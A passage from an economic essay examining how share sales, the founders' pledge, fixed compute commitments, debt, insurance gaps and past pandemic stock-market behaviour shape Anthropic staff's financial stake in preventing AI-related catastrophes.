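Financial advisers usually tell people not to keep most of their wealth in one company, especially the one that pays their salary. Anthropic staff who follow this advice will have much less at stake in a few years. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely in any month of the next five years, and an employee sells 10% of their shares immediately, 35% after four months and the rest after a year. On average over the five years, this employee has about 13% as much at risk as a colleague who never sells [(0.9 × 4 + 0.55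 × 8) ÷ 60].

Selling shares reduces an employee's gain from a release that raises the share price as well as their loss from any harm it causes. These effects do not cancel out, because the gain and the loss come at different times. If Anthropic drops a safeguard and the share price rises by 1% the next day, an employee who sells that week keeps the whole gain, and their shares are exposed to the added danger for only a few days. An employee who must hold the shares for another year has that exposure for the full year. Staff therefore have a stronger financial reason to care about delayed harm under a long lock-up than when they can sell at any time.

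Selling also makes a cautious employee less worried about their remaining shares, as the safe bonds did in the earlier example. After the employee with $40 million of shares and $1 million of other wealth sells 45% of the shares for cash, the filter has to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.95 percentage points instead of 0.64, even if they plan to keep the rest.

New equity awards partly offset this at companies that give them to staff every year. Many people also keep shares because they expect them to rise or want to put off paying tax. Someone who has already sold $50 million of shares may still have another $50 million at risk, but no longer needs it to live comfortably.

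### The founders' pledge

Each of Anthropic's seven founders was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). All seven have pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropy, which could total more than $100 billion.

A founder who keeps this pledge has about $4 billion left for personal use. If the share price fell by 90%, that would shrink to $400 million, a loss of $3.6 billion. Without the pledge, the founder would lose $18 billion. The pledge therefore reduces how much personal wealth the founder has at stake in a safety decision, but it doesn't reduce how effective a safeguard must be to benefit a founder who cares only about personal wealth.

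But people who promise most of their fortune to charity presumably care what the money achieves. The same fall would take $14.4 billion from the causes they meant to support, so they may feel the whole loss. The loss to those causes depends on when the donors give. If a charity receives the shares early and sells them, a later catastrophe wouldn't reduce the proceeds. Shares that a founder has promised but still holds would fall with the rest.

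Anthropic's founders could give away nearly all their wealth in the company and still outvote all other shareholders combined on most matters. According to Anthropic's filing, a company the founders own holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on those matters and no right to profits. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board, are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, just as the evaluators paid in cash have none.

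## Debts, fixed payments and insurance in AI company filings

A company has to pay its suppliers, landlords and lenders before its shareholders get anything, so what staff would lose in a catastrophe depends partly on what their employer has already promised to others. Anthropic described many of these promises in its prospectus, the document American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. The first public version came out on October 26, 2026.

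### What Anthropic tells investors about misuse and suppliers

About 94 pages of the prospectus cover risk factors, which warn investors about what could go wrong. Besides the infrastructure and biology warnings described earlier, Anthropic says that its most capable models could help people who want dangerous weapons and that its safeguards might fail, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A severe incident could lead to lawsuits and regulatory costs and drive customers away. Anthropic also warns that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could weaken its position against competitors. Investors learn that L and g in the earlier formula both exist, but not how large either is.

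Most of those costs are legal or reputational. The passages on computing are more informative about direct damage to the business. Anthropic rents nearly all its computing, and it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its models run on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This variety protects it if one supplier has trouble, but not if a whole region loses power.

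American companies usually also warn about earthquakes, epidemics and power cuts, in stock phrases that could apply to almost any business. Amazon (2026), for example, ended its second-quarter results with a long list of things that might affect it, including "world events" and "system interruptions", but the list doesn't mention pandemics by name.

Some of Anthropic's electricity contracts last 20 years, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center operator's power purchases. Some planned data centers will have their own gas-fired power plants, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel with no cap on the price. An attack on gas pipelines could therefore raise Anthropic's costs even if all its data centers stayed on.

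### Payments that continue when customers leave

Anthropic buys most of its computing through fixed commitments, contracts that oblige it to pay whether or not it needs what it ordered. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put these commitments at $750 billion. An amended prospectus had raised the figure to $895.4 billion by early November, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, and at that rate it would take about 13 years to bring in $895.4 billion.

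Other published totals differ because Anthropic's own measures overlap and some leave out recent contracts. Nor is every dollar firm. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, added up seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them, or $441 billion. The four largest cloud contracts, which Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, sets out in detail, show how much the terms vary:

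| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious, uncorrected breach by Microsoft; it can also cancel capacity that never arrives |
| Google | About $114.5 billion | July 2033 | After a serious, uncorrected breach by Google |
| Amazon | $110 billion | April 2036 | After a serious, uncorrected breach by Amazon |
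| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | From early 2027, at 90 days' notice |

Anthropic's customers can cut their spending much more easily than Anthropic can cut its payments to suppliers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic's non-cancellable commitments to suppliers were about 41 times that amount. Anthropic now offers lower prices to businesses that agree to spend a minimum amount over several years.

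Anthropic had good reason to accept this imbalance, because it has repeatedly had too little computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted its models and has to order capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The approach worked while revenue grew faster than computing and infrastructure costs, which fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. But in the third quarter, $5 billion of short-term computing helped turn a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss, even though revenue had risen by almost half.

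Fixed payments would probably hurt Anthropic more in a pandemic than in a blackout. In a pandemic the data centers keep running, so suppliers deliver what they promised and Anthropic owes the full amount, no matter how many customers it has lost. If an attack shuts the data centers down, the suppliers may have failed to deliver, and Anthropic might owe less, depending on what its contracts excuse. Equipment leases are often stricter than cloud contracts and can require rent even while the machines are idle.

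### An invented example

A hypothetical developer has revenue of 100 a year, fixed computing payments of 60 and other costs of 30, leaving a profit of 10. A catastrophe then reduces its revenue by 30%.

| | Before | Nothing cut | Other costs cut by 30% | All costs cut by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Computing | 60 | 60 | 60 | 42 |
| Other costs | 30 | 30 | 21 | 21 |
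| Profit | 10 | −20 | −11 | 7 |

The company makes a loss even after dismissing staff and cancelling advertising, because it can't cut computing. If it could cut computing along with everything else, its profit would fall by 30%, the same as its revenue. If it has 30 in cash, the money lasts 18 months if it cuts nothing and 33 months if it cuts its other costs.

Suppose also that investors valued the business at 200 before the catastrophe and that the company owes lenders 50. Its shares were then worth 180 (200 plus 30 in cash, minus 50 in debt). If the company cuts nothing, it has only 10 in cash left after a year.

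| Value of the business after one bad year | Value left for shareholders | Shareholders' loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200, because investors expect a full recovery | 160 | 11% |
| 100 | 60 | 67% |
| 40 | 0 | 100% |

So the same bad year could cost shareholders a tenth of their money or all of it, depending on what investors expect next. Debt magnifies the loss. Without it, shareholders would have lost 52% in the middle case instead of 67%.

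Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so if the business is worth less than 40, the rest of the loss falls on lenders and suppliers. Shareholders then have a reason to gamble on dropping an expensive safeguard, because their shares are already worthless and the move might bring in enough revenue to give them some value again, even if it could also lead to another catastrophe.

### How one missed payment can spread

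A company can also fail while its business is still worth more than its debts. Loan agreements often contain a cross-default clause, under which missing a payment on another contract counts as a default on the loan. Suppose the invented developer has 10 in cash, a business worth 100, and loans of 50 due over five years. It withholds a payment of 2 from a computing supplier over a dispute. If the loans have cross-default clauses, the lenders can demand all 50 immediately. The company can't sell its business in a week to raise the money, so the missed payment could bankrupt it.

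Mills reports that Anthropic similarly warns that missing certain obligations could put it in default on others, forcing it to repay debts sooner and endangering its access to computing. Losing computing would be especially harmful because Anthropic would then have less to sell to its remaining customers.

In practice, lenders and suppliers often agree to wait for payment. A data center that a supplier has built for Anthropic is worth more with a paying tenant, and a lender who forces a bankruptcy may recover only part of the loan. Companies can rely on this less in a catastrophe, when lenders may be short of money themselves and many borrowers are asking for more time.

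For now, Anthropic also has a lot of cash. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, which added roughly $90 billion. If its revenue fell to half the third quarter's level while its costs stayed the same, it would lose about $9 billion a quarter, and the combined $210 billion would last almost six years.

But Anthropic's costs will rise as new capacity arrives. It expected its payments to SpaceXAI alone to reach $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, more than half of what the whole company cost to run in the third quarter. If total costs doubled and revenue stayed at the lower level, the money would last about two years. This estimate slightly overstates the danger, because Anthropic pays some of its costs in shares and could end the SpaceXAI contracts.

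A pandemic or blackout that depressed demand for a few months would therefore be very unlikely to bankrupt Anthropic. Its share price could still fall steeply, since investors paid $1.1 trillion mainly for growth. Shareholders can't count on Anthropic's cash to limit the fall, as a large cash holding normally would, because they might get none of it if the business failed. The company has $441 billion in commitments it can't cancel, about twice its cash, and suppliers' claims would come before shareholders'.

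### Amazon's other income

Amazon's other businesses would help protect it from the same shock. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon made an operating profit of $27.5 billion, including $16.6 billion from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Most of the rest came from retail and advertising. If AWS had lost 30% of its $42.2 billion in sales and cut no costs, its profit would have fallen to $3.9 billion, but Amazon would still have made $14.8 billion. The same percentage fall in revenue would have increased Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss from $567 million to $5.7 billion.

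Amazon is spending more cash than its operations bring in, though. Over the year to June, its operations generated $161.4 billion in cash and it spent $169.0 billion on property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives, leaving free cash flow of minus $7.6 billion. Amazon attributes the increase in spending mainly to AI. In the first half of 2026 it took on $67.0 billion of long-term debt, compared with $0.7 billion a year earlier. It could save a lot of cash by building fewer data centers, as long as it hasn't already signed the contracts, but it would still have to repay the debt.

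Amazon's net profit of $62.6 billion for the quarter makes the company look richer than it is, because it includes $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic. That other income was nearly twice what Amazon earned from its operations, and it brought in no cash.

Amazon could lose this gain. Its agreement with Anthropic caps its stake at 12% unless Amazon waives the limit. At the offer price, 12% of Anthropic is worth about $132 billion. If the shares fell 80%, Amazon would lose up to $106 billion on paper, or nearly a year of its operating profit at the second quarter's rate. Anthropic might be struggling to pay its $110 billion minimum to AWS at the same time, so Amazon could lose money as both an owner and a supplier, though it would probably survive both losses.

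### Suppliers that are also investors

Google and Amazon have agreed to provide Anthropic with more money, on conditions that a catastrophe could make impossible to meet. Google offered up to $20 billion, a sum that could have shrunk by as much as half when Google bought shares alongside the listing. Google can withhold money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so a pandemic that reduced sales could cut off this funding. Amazon offered up to $15 billion, which becomes available in steps as new computing capacity comes into use. An attack that delayed new data centers could therefore cut off Amazon's money.

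Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover them by withholding money it owes Anthropic under other contracts. Amazon would then be repaid without having to claim alongside other creditors, and Anthropic would lose income it had expected.

Other companies' filings show how an AI company's losses might spread to its suppliers and lenders. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* pieced together Anthropic's obligations from its suppliers' documents before Anthropic had published its own. One financing company took on about $35 billion of debt to buy Google's AI chips, which it leases to Anthropic. The chip maker Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. If a disaster stopped Anthropic from paying rent, the financing company might be unable to pay its lenders and Broadcom would have to, so Broadcom's shareholders could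 lose money even if the disaster didn't affect its own business.

SpaceX's prospectus from earlier in 2026 describes an agreement with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI's larger set of agreements has the same notice period after the first few months. The short notice period helps Anthropic in a slump, because it can stop paying within about three months. But in a shortage, such as after an attack that destroyed many data centers elsewhere, SpaceX could give notice and rent its surviving machines to someone who would pay more.

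A supplier can also leave a deal out of its filings. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, announced a contract with Anthropic in April 2026 that press reports valued at $6.8 billion. As of July, Cape Fear Advisors had found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's filings that year.

OpenAI's finances in 2025 were much weaker than Anthropic's are now. Its accounts for that year, made public through the journalist Ed Zitron, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, a part-owner of OpenAI. A 30% fall in revenue would have increased the operating loss by 19%, from $20.9 billion to $24.8 billion. A company in that position may be in less danger from losing customers than from a panic in which investors refuse to cover the loss it already expected.

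The ties between these companies also make a rescue more likely. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would each lose an investment and a large customer if Anthropic failed, so they have a strong reason to postpone its bills or lend it more money. But rescuers usually want shares in return, which would leave staff owning a smaller part of the company.

### What insurers could cover

Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, would have the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that insurers may also lack the expertise.

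Insurers can afford to replace a burned house because most of their other customers' houses are still standing. In a pandemic or a long national blackout, millions of customers would claim at once, while the insurers' own investments were probably losing value. Insurers also lack the expertise to price AI catastrophes, because they set prices from past losses and nobody has records of past AI catastrophes. An insurer that can't estimate the risk will either charge a very high price or refuse to cover it.

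The warning is mainly about harm to other people, but insurance for a developer's own lost income also has gaps. Such policies usually pay only after physical damage to insured property, and many exclude epidemics and war. Cyberattack policies often exclude failures of the public power grid. The sums insured would also be very large. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's annual revenue is $68 billion, roughly what the most expensive hurricanes have cost insurers.

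A lack of insurance leaves more of the loss with shareholders and so raises L. If a policy would replace the lost profits, staff would have less financial reason to prevent the catastrophe. But an insurer that understood the risk would charge more for a dangerous model than for a safe one. Removing a safeguard would then raise the company's premiums even in a year without a catastrophe, when staff still hold their shares and can see the effect. Without insurance, staff may lose no money from the extra danger unless the catastrophe happens.

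### How far to trust the warnings

Lawyers write risk factors largely to protect the company. Investors in a new listing can sue if the prospectus leaves out something important, and a company that warned them has a better defense. Adding another risk has almost no downside, so a long list is weak evidence of danger. According to a count in Mills, Anthropic used 69,800 words on risk factors, compared with Meta's 15,600. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and poses no obvious threat to civilization, used 50,400.

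The warnings also don't include probabilities. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The risk factors give no such figure for extinction, a pandemic or a blackout, so investors can't tell from them whether Anthropic considers a misuse catastrophe more likely than, for example, a price war.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down both the risks and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Anthropic does have a legal reason to be careful. As Chakravorti points out, it tells investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the filing is accurate or adequate, according to the usual notice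 on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The risk factors show that Anthropic's directors had considered catastrophic misuse by October 2026, so they couldn't later call it unforeseeable. Listing the risk doesn't mean they expected it to cost shareholders much.

The accounts and contract terms are better evidence because auditors checked the results for 2023 to 2025, and a supplier would object if Anthropic misstated what it owed. But these figures go out of date quickly. Between the end of June and the October filing, Anthropic signed or changed agreements that added about $245 billion to its minimum payments.

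## How technology shares fared in the COVID-19 pandemic

Anthropic's prospectus contains no estimate of how far its shares would fall in a pandemic. The closest substitute is how investors priced listed technology companies during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 33.7% of its value between February 19 and March 23, 2020. By April 17 it had risen 29% from that low, according to *What Explains the COVID-19 Stock Market?* (Cox, Greenwald and Ludvigson, 2020), but it was still about 15% below its peak. Technology shares fell too, as they usually do when the market is in trouble. In the 46 worst months between the end of 1999 and 2024, the information technology sector lost an average of 7.7%, compared with 6.3% for the whole index, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices.

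The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record high on June 4, 2020 (Fortune, 2020). The broader Nasdaq index finished the year up 43.6%. Fortune (2021) attributed the gain to enthusiasm for technology shares, trillions of dollars of government stimulus and Federal Reserve policy.

The table follows $1 million of shares in several sectors of the S&P 500, using yearly returns that include dividends.

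| Sector, with some large members | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Value at end of 2021 | Value at end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology (Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia) | +43.9% | +34.5% | −28.2% | $1.94 million | $1.39 million |
| Communication services (Alphabet, Meta) | +23.6% | +21.6% | −39.9% | $1.50 million | $0.90 million |
| Consumer discretionary (Amazon) | +33.3% | +24.4% | −37.0% | $1.66 million | $1.04 million |
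| Energy | −33.7% | +54.6% | +65.7% | $1.03 million | $1.70 million |
| Whole S&P 500 | +18.4% | +28.7% | −18.1% | $1.52 million | $1.25 million |

*The last two columns assume $1 million invested at the end of 2019 and never sold.*

An employee who couldn't sell, and whose shares matched the information technology sector, would have kept the original $1 million and about two-fifths of the gain they had at the end of 2021. If the shares had matched the communication services sector instead, the employee would have ended up with slightly less than $1 million. Oil companies did worst in 2020 but had made their shareholders the most money by the end of 2022. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, compared 17 sectors and found a correlation of −0.81 between their returns in 2020–21 and in 2022, so the sectors that gained most in the pandemic generally lost most afterward.

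An employee's gain or loss would therefore have depended heavily on when a lock-up began. Shares that matched the technology sector's returns would have gained 44% during a one-year lock-up starting at the end of 2019, but lost 28% during one starting at the end of 2021. Stock options awarded at late-2021 prices would not have been worth exercising a year later.

The pandemic's contribution to the 2022 loss is debatable. Hudgins and Khan (2023), writing for S&P Global, link the loss to inflation, which peaked at 9.1% in June, and to the Federal Reserve's rapid interest rate increases. Some of that inflation came from pandemic relief spending and disrupted supply, and some from Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

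### What these returns imply for L

L is the fraction of share value that a catastrophe destroys. Calculating it from these returns requires knowing what the shares would have been worth without the pandemic, which can only be estimated. The information technology sector had returned about 20% a year in the five years to 2019. At that pace, $1 million would have grown to $1.74 million by the end of 2022, so the actual $1.39 million implies an L of about 20%. But 20% a year was exceptional. Compared with growth at the sector's average since 1999, 8.3% a year, the employee came out 10% ahead, which implies an L of about −10%.

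Either way, L is low enough that the staff of a typical large technology company have little financial reason to prevent a pandemic like COVID-19.

The gains also came from only a few companies, which sector averages don't show. Apple returned 82.3% in 2020 and Microsoft 42.5%, and with Amazon they accounted for more than half of the S&P 500's return, according to S&P Global (2021). Without its 30 largest companies, the index would have fallen by 0.03%.

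### Companies that could work at a distance

In *Disaster Resilience and Asset Prices* (2020), Pagano, Wagner and Zechner tested whether investors favored companies that could keep operating while people stayed apart. Their main measure was the share of employees in each industry whose jobs depend on face-to-face communication or physical closeness to others. The economists Koren and Pető had built it from American data on the tasks in each occupation. Pagano and colleagues sorted 3,614 American companies by this measure and classified the half with the lowest shares as resilient.

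They then separated resilience from ordinary risk. They used 2019 data to estimate how strongly each share usually moved with the market, and subtracted the movement this predicted from the share's actual return. The remainder is called the market-adjusted return. For example, a share that usually moves one and a half times as much as the market should fall 30% when the market falls 20%. If the share falls only 10%, its market-adjusted return is +20%, although its owner has lost money.

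Between February 24 and March 20, 2020, both groups of shares fell sharply, but the resilient group fell about 10 percentage points less. Adjusted for the market, the resilient group gained about 10% and the other group lost about 15%. Further adjustments for factors such as company size and profitability reduced this 25-point gap to 15 to 20 points. Mining and water transport did 40 to 50 points worse than computer makers and publishers (a category that includes software companies).

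For the first quarter, Pagano and colleagues give market-adjusted returns of 19% for Apple, 12% for Microsoft and 33% for Google, against −38% for Marriott and −53% for United Airlines. Reading these figures as profits would overstate how well the technology companies did, because Apple's and Alphabet's share prices fell by about 13% that quarter and Microsoft's ended where it had started. Google's 33% is also hard to reconcile with a market that fell 20%, because it implies that Google's shares would normally have dropped by about 46%. The averages for thousands of companies are safer to rely on than any one of these figures.

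The advantage was also short-lived. A revised version of *Disaster Resilience and Asset Prices* (2021) followed the shares to the end of 2020. It put the gap in February and March at 13 or 17 points, depending on the adjustment, and found that most of it had closed by the end of June and almost all of it by December. Between late March and the end of June, the expected wait for a widely available vaccine fell from about three years to less than one, and companies that depended on personal contact no longer looked certain to fail.

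This is compatible with the 44% gain in technology shares that year. Resilient companies' shares tend to move more than the market, so when the whole market recovered, the adjustment counted much of their gain as normal. Staff who hold shares keep the whole gain, whatever caused it.

### What option prices showed

Pagano and colleagues also used option prices to estimate the return investors demanded for the risk of owning each share. Options cost more when investors think the share price could move a lot in either direction, and a formula from earlier research converts option prices into an expected return. Investors who demand a higher return will pay less for a share.

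At the height of the crisis, one-month options implied expected returns of about 300% a year on United Airlines and the cruise company Royal Caribbean. By early April, two-year options implied about 40% a year for United and 60% for Royal Caribbean, compared with 3% to 4% for Apple and Microsoft. Across the whole sample at the end of March, investors required about 4% a year more over two years to hold shares in the less resilient firms than in the more resilient ones.

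Most of this difference also faded. At the peak, companies one standard deviation more exposed to social distancing than average had to offer investors almost 4% a year extra. In December 2020 they still had to offer about 1% extra, according to the revised version. So even after investors knew vaccines worked, they were paying a little more for shares in resilient companies, as rare-disaster theory predicts.

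It is less certain whether investors were already paying more for resilient companies before the pandemic. The first version of the paper by Pagano and colleagues reports that these companies had also outperformed over the previous six years, by about as much in total as during the crash. Pagano and colleagues inferred that investors had gradually learned to fear pandemics, perhaps because of SARS, Ebola and public warnings by Barack Obama and Bill Gates. A simpler explanation is that the resilient group included many technology companies, whose profits grew unusually fast in those years for reasons unrelated to disease. The abstract and introduction of the revised version no longer mention the earlier outperformance.

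The measure misclassified some companies. Boeing and Tripadvisor were rated resilient because many of their staff can work from home, but investors treated them much like the airlines and hotels they depend on. Amazon and Netflix were rated vulnerable but did well. An AI developer would score highly because its engineers can work almost anywhere, but its shares would also depend on whether its customers could stay open and keep paying, which the measure doesn't capture.

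### Trade, debt and cash

Ramelli and Wagner (2020), in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, found that shares in American companies with close trading links to China did badly first, in January and most of February. After Italy imposed its first lockdown on February 23, investors began to worry about companies' finances. Shares in companies with little cash or a lot of debt fell further than others in the same industry, and cash and debt mattered more in the industries that the pandemic had hit hardest. Ramelli and Wagner found that these worries eased only partly after the Federal Reserve promised on March 23 to support lending to large companies.

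*How Valuable is Financial Flexibility when Revenue Stops?* (Fahlenbrach, Rageth and Stulz, 2020) measures the size of this effect. It defines financially flexible companies as those with plenty of cash, little debt due within a year and little long-term debt. Between February 3 and March 23, the shares of highly flexible companies fell 9.7 percentage points, or 26%, less than those of inflexible companies in the same industry. This works out to a fall of roughly 28% instead of 37%.

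On March 24, when it became likely that Congress would pass a relief bill, the stock market had its best day since 2008. Shares of inflexible companies gained more from the news, but at the end of May, shares of the most flexible companies were still 8.3 points ahead of the others.

Some of the smaller results bear on AI companies. Companies with high overheads, which are difficult to cut quickly, lost more. Heavy spending on research made no visible difference. Owning several different businesses didn't either, so Amazon's retail arm and Google's advertising may not protect their shareholders much. However, COVID-19 hit most industries at the same time, and an attack on data centers might not.

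Fahlenbrach, Rageth and Stulz (2021) add in the published version that cash was more valuable to companies that were more exposed to the pandemic. The pattern also appeared outside the United States. In *Corporate Immunity to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Ding and colleagues (2020) studied more than 6,000 companies in 56 economies and found that share prices fell less at those with more cash, less debt and larger profits.

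### A stock market unlike the economy

In April 2020, American unemployment reached 14.7% while share prices were recovering. Papanikolaou and Schmidt (2022), in *Working Remotely and the Supply-Side Impact of COVID-19*, explain part of this contrast. In sectors where fewer people could work from home, firms cut more jobs, their shares did worse, their expected revenue growth fell more, and they were more likely to default. But these sectors are a smaller part of the stock market than of the economy, so a share index understates the economic damage.

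According to the 2020 version of the paper, lower-paid workers suffered most from these disruptions, especially women with young children. Few of them would have owned many technology shares. This is a problem for at least the financial form of the shared-fate argument, because many technology staff became richer during the same pandemic.

### Why the market recovered before the economy

Lower expected earnings explain only a small part of the crash, according to a model of the American stock market that Cox and colleagues estimated on data going back to 1952. Professional forecasters surveyed in May 2020 expected output to shrink by more than 9% in a single quarter and then start recovering. In the model, a loss that brief explains less than 1% of the fall in share prices because, as in the earlier example of a company that loses one year's profit, most of a share's value lies in the years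 after the disaster. If the loss had been permanent, it would have explained less than a quarter of the fall.

Short-term interest rates fell by about 1.4 percentage points, which in the model is enough to reverse at most 11% of the crash. Cox and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a large swing in investors' willingness to take risks. They reach this conclusion by elimination, so "willingness to take risks" is partly a label for whatever the other causes leave unexplained.

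Cox and colleagues also looked at how share prices moved in the half hour around each Federal Reserve announcement. The S&P 500 gained a total of about 8% around five announcements about emergency lending. It fell sharply around news of ordinary measures, such as interest rate cuts, apparently because investors thought them inadequate. On April 9 the Federal Reserve promised up to $2.3 trillion in loans, but its crisis programs had lent only about $101 billion by the end of July. The researchers take this as evidence that sentiment mattered more than substance.

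The Federal Reserve's promise could have helped companies to borrow even if the Fed lent them nothing, because private lenders are more willing to lend when they know that a central bank will step in if the market freezes.

Interest rates look more important over a longer period. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen (2022), in *A Stock Return Decomposition Using Observables*, used the yields on government bonds with maturities of up to 30 years. They agree that the crash came mostly from investors demanding a higher return for risk, with lower expected earnings as a second cause. But they attribute the market's large gain over 2020 as a whole to falling inflation-adjusted yields, and its fall in 2022 to rising yields. These findings don't contradict the other study, which covered a few weeks in spring and used a three-month interest rate.

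Share prices also responded more to surprises than to the number of people ill. In *Aggregate and Firm-Level Stock Returns During Pandemics, in Real Time*, Alfaro, Chari and colleagues (2020) estimated that when projected infections unexpectedly doubled, the American market fell by 4% to 11% the next day. The market could therefore recover while infections were still rising, as long as they rose less than investors had expected.

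### Would the same conditions help AI firms now?

Technology shares rose in 2020 under unusually favorable conditions. Electricity and networks kept running, essential staff kept going to work, governments supported people's incomes, and interest rates fell. The largest technology companies also had enough cash to need little outside help.

The first two conditions would probably hold for AI firms if another pandemic were about as deadly as COVID-19. A virus doesn't damage power plants or cables, and the people who run them mostly stayed at work in 2020. New York's grid operator had control-room staff live on site for weeks to avoid infection. AI data centers use far more electricity than the ones that carried video calls in 2020, but they need similar technicians and drivers. Factories are more vulnerable, as the chip shortage later in the pandemic showed. In an attack on infrastructure,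 the first condition would fail immediately.

Government support is harder to predict. The CARES Act, signed on March 27, 2020, provided about $2 trillion of relief. Congress could do this again, although the federal government now has much more debt. Checks to households would help AI developers less directly than they helped online shops. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, so it would gain more from a program that kept companies open.

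A similar fall in interest rates would help AI developers more than it helped Apple, because their profits are further in the future. But central banks can cut rates freely only when inflation is low. If a disaster reduced the supply of goods more than people's spending, prices would rise and the central bank might have to raise rates instead. Losses like those of 2022 could then occur during the emergency itself.

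The cash condition is the one frontier developers are least likely to meet. Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2019 and were making large profits. Anthropic has at least as much after its listing, but its fixed commitments and recent operating loss leave it less to spare. Anthropic might still look flexible by the measure Fahlenbrach and colleagues used, because future payments for computing mostly don't count as debt, but in a slump those payments would use up its cash in much the same way as debt payments would.

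Amazon's heavy spending and borrowing make it less financially secure than the large technology firms were in 2020, but it can still rely on large operating profits.

### How far one pandemic can be a guide

The return studies compare thousands of companies, but all those companies went through the same pandemic, which killed only a small fraction of people, and had the same relief bills and vaccines. The studies are good evidence of which companies did better than others in 2020, but much weaker evidence of how technology shares as a whole would do in a different pandemic.

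The winners were also unlike today's frontier developers. Zoom, the video-call company, is closer to them in age, having been on the stock market for less than a year when the pandemic began. As demand for its service surged, its shares rose from about $68 at the end of 2019 to $337 a year later. By the end of 2022 they were back at $68, so an employee who held on throughout gained almost nothing. Unlike Anthropic, however, Zoom was profitable and did not have to pay huge computing bills out of shrinking revenue.

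In a pandemic of similar severity, an L near zero or negative is plausible for a developer that stays funded and keeps its customers. Its shares could still fall by more than a third in the first few weeks, which would hurt employees who had to sell or had borrowed against their shares, and the company itself if it had to raise money before prices recovered.

Investors also regained confidence in hotels and airlines once a vaccine looked likely. After an engineered pandemic, a vaccine would reassure them much less if they expected another attack.

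## What a much deadlier pandemic would do to AI firms

The seven million reported deaths from COVID-19 were about 0.1% of the world's population. *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020) reports that the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 2.1%, or 40 million people. The published version, *Macroeconomics of the Great Influenza Pandemic, 1918–1920* (2022), estimates that the same death rate today would mean about 160 million deaths.

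Death rates varied widely between countries. Australia kept the virus out during 1918 with a quarantine and eventually lost 0.3% of its people, while India lost 5.2%. Barro and colleagues compared 42 countries and estimated that each additional 1% of the population that died was associated with a fall of about 3% in output per person. At the worldwide death rate, the typical country lost about 6% of its output and 8% of its consumption. The data fit either a full recovery afterward or a permanent loss, which would have hurt share prices much more.

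By the same method, a 2.1% death rate lowered stock returns by 28 percentage points after inflation. At the American death rate of 0.5%, the effect would have been 7 points. Both figures are very uncertain. The 95% range around the 28 points runs from a 62-point loss to a 7-point gain.

Consumer prices also rose about 21 points faster at the 2.1% death rate, so much of the loss may have come from inflation rather than falling share prices. Short-term government debt lost 14 points after inflation, so an employee who had sold shares and kept the proceeds in safe assets would also have become poorer.

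If a similar pandemic cut the value of a developer's shares by 28%, the filter in the earlier example would benefit a risk-neutral employee only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 3.6 percentage points. If the shares lost 7%, the filter would have to lower that chance by more than about 14 points.

### The American economy in 1918

The 1918 flu did surprisingly little damage to American business. *What Happened to the US Economy During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic?* (Velde, 2020) uses weekly and monthly records because the worst of the epidemic was too brief to show up clearly in annual ones. Industrial output fell by 20% between July 1918 and January 1919 but recovered within months. Business failures kept falling, and the last quarter of 1918 had the lowest monthly totals that the credit agency Bradstreet had ever recorded. In the recession of 1920–21, industrial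 output fell by half and failures rose four- or fivefold.

The recession was short, and Velde attributes most of it to the end of the First World War. Factory employment in New York State fell by 4% in October 1918, when the flu was at its worst, and recovered in November. It then fell by 8% between December and the following June, as industry adjusted to peace. Mail-order sellers gained from the epidemic, with November sales 13% above their August level, while sales at five-and-ten-cent stores fell by 13% in October.

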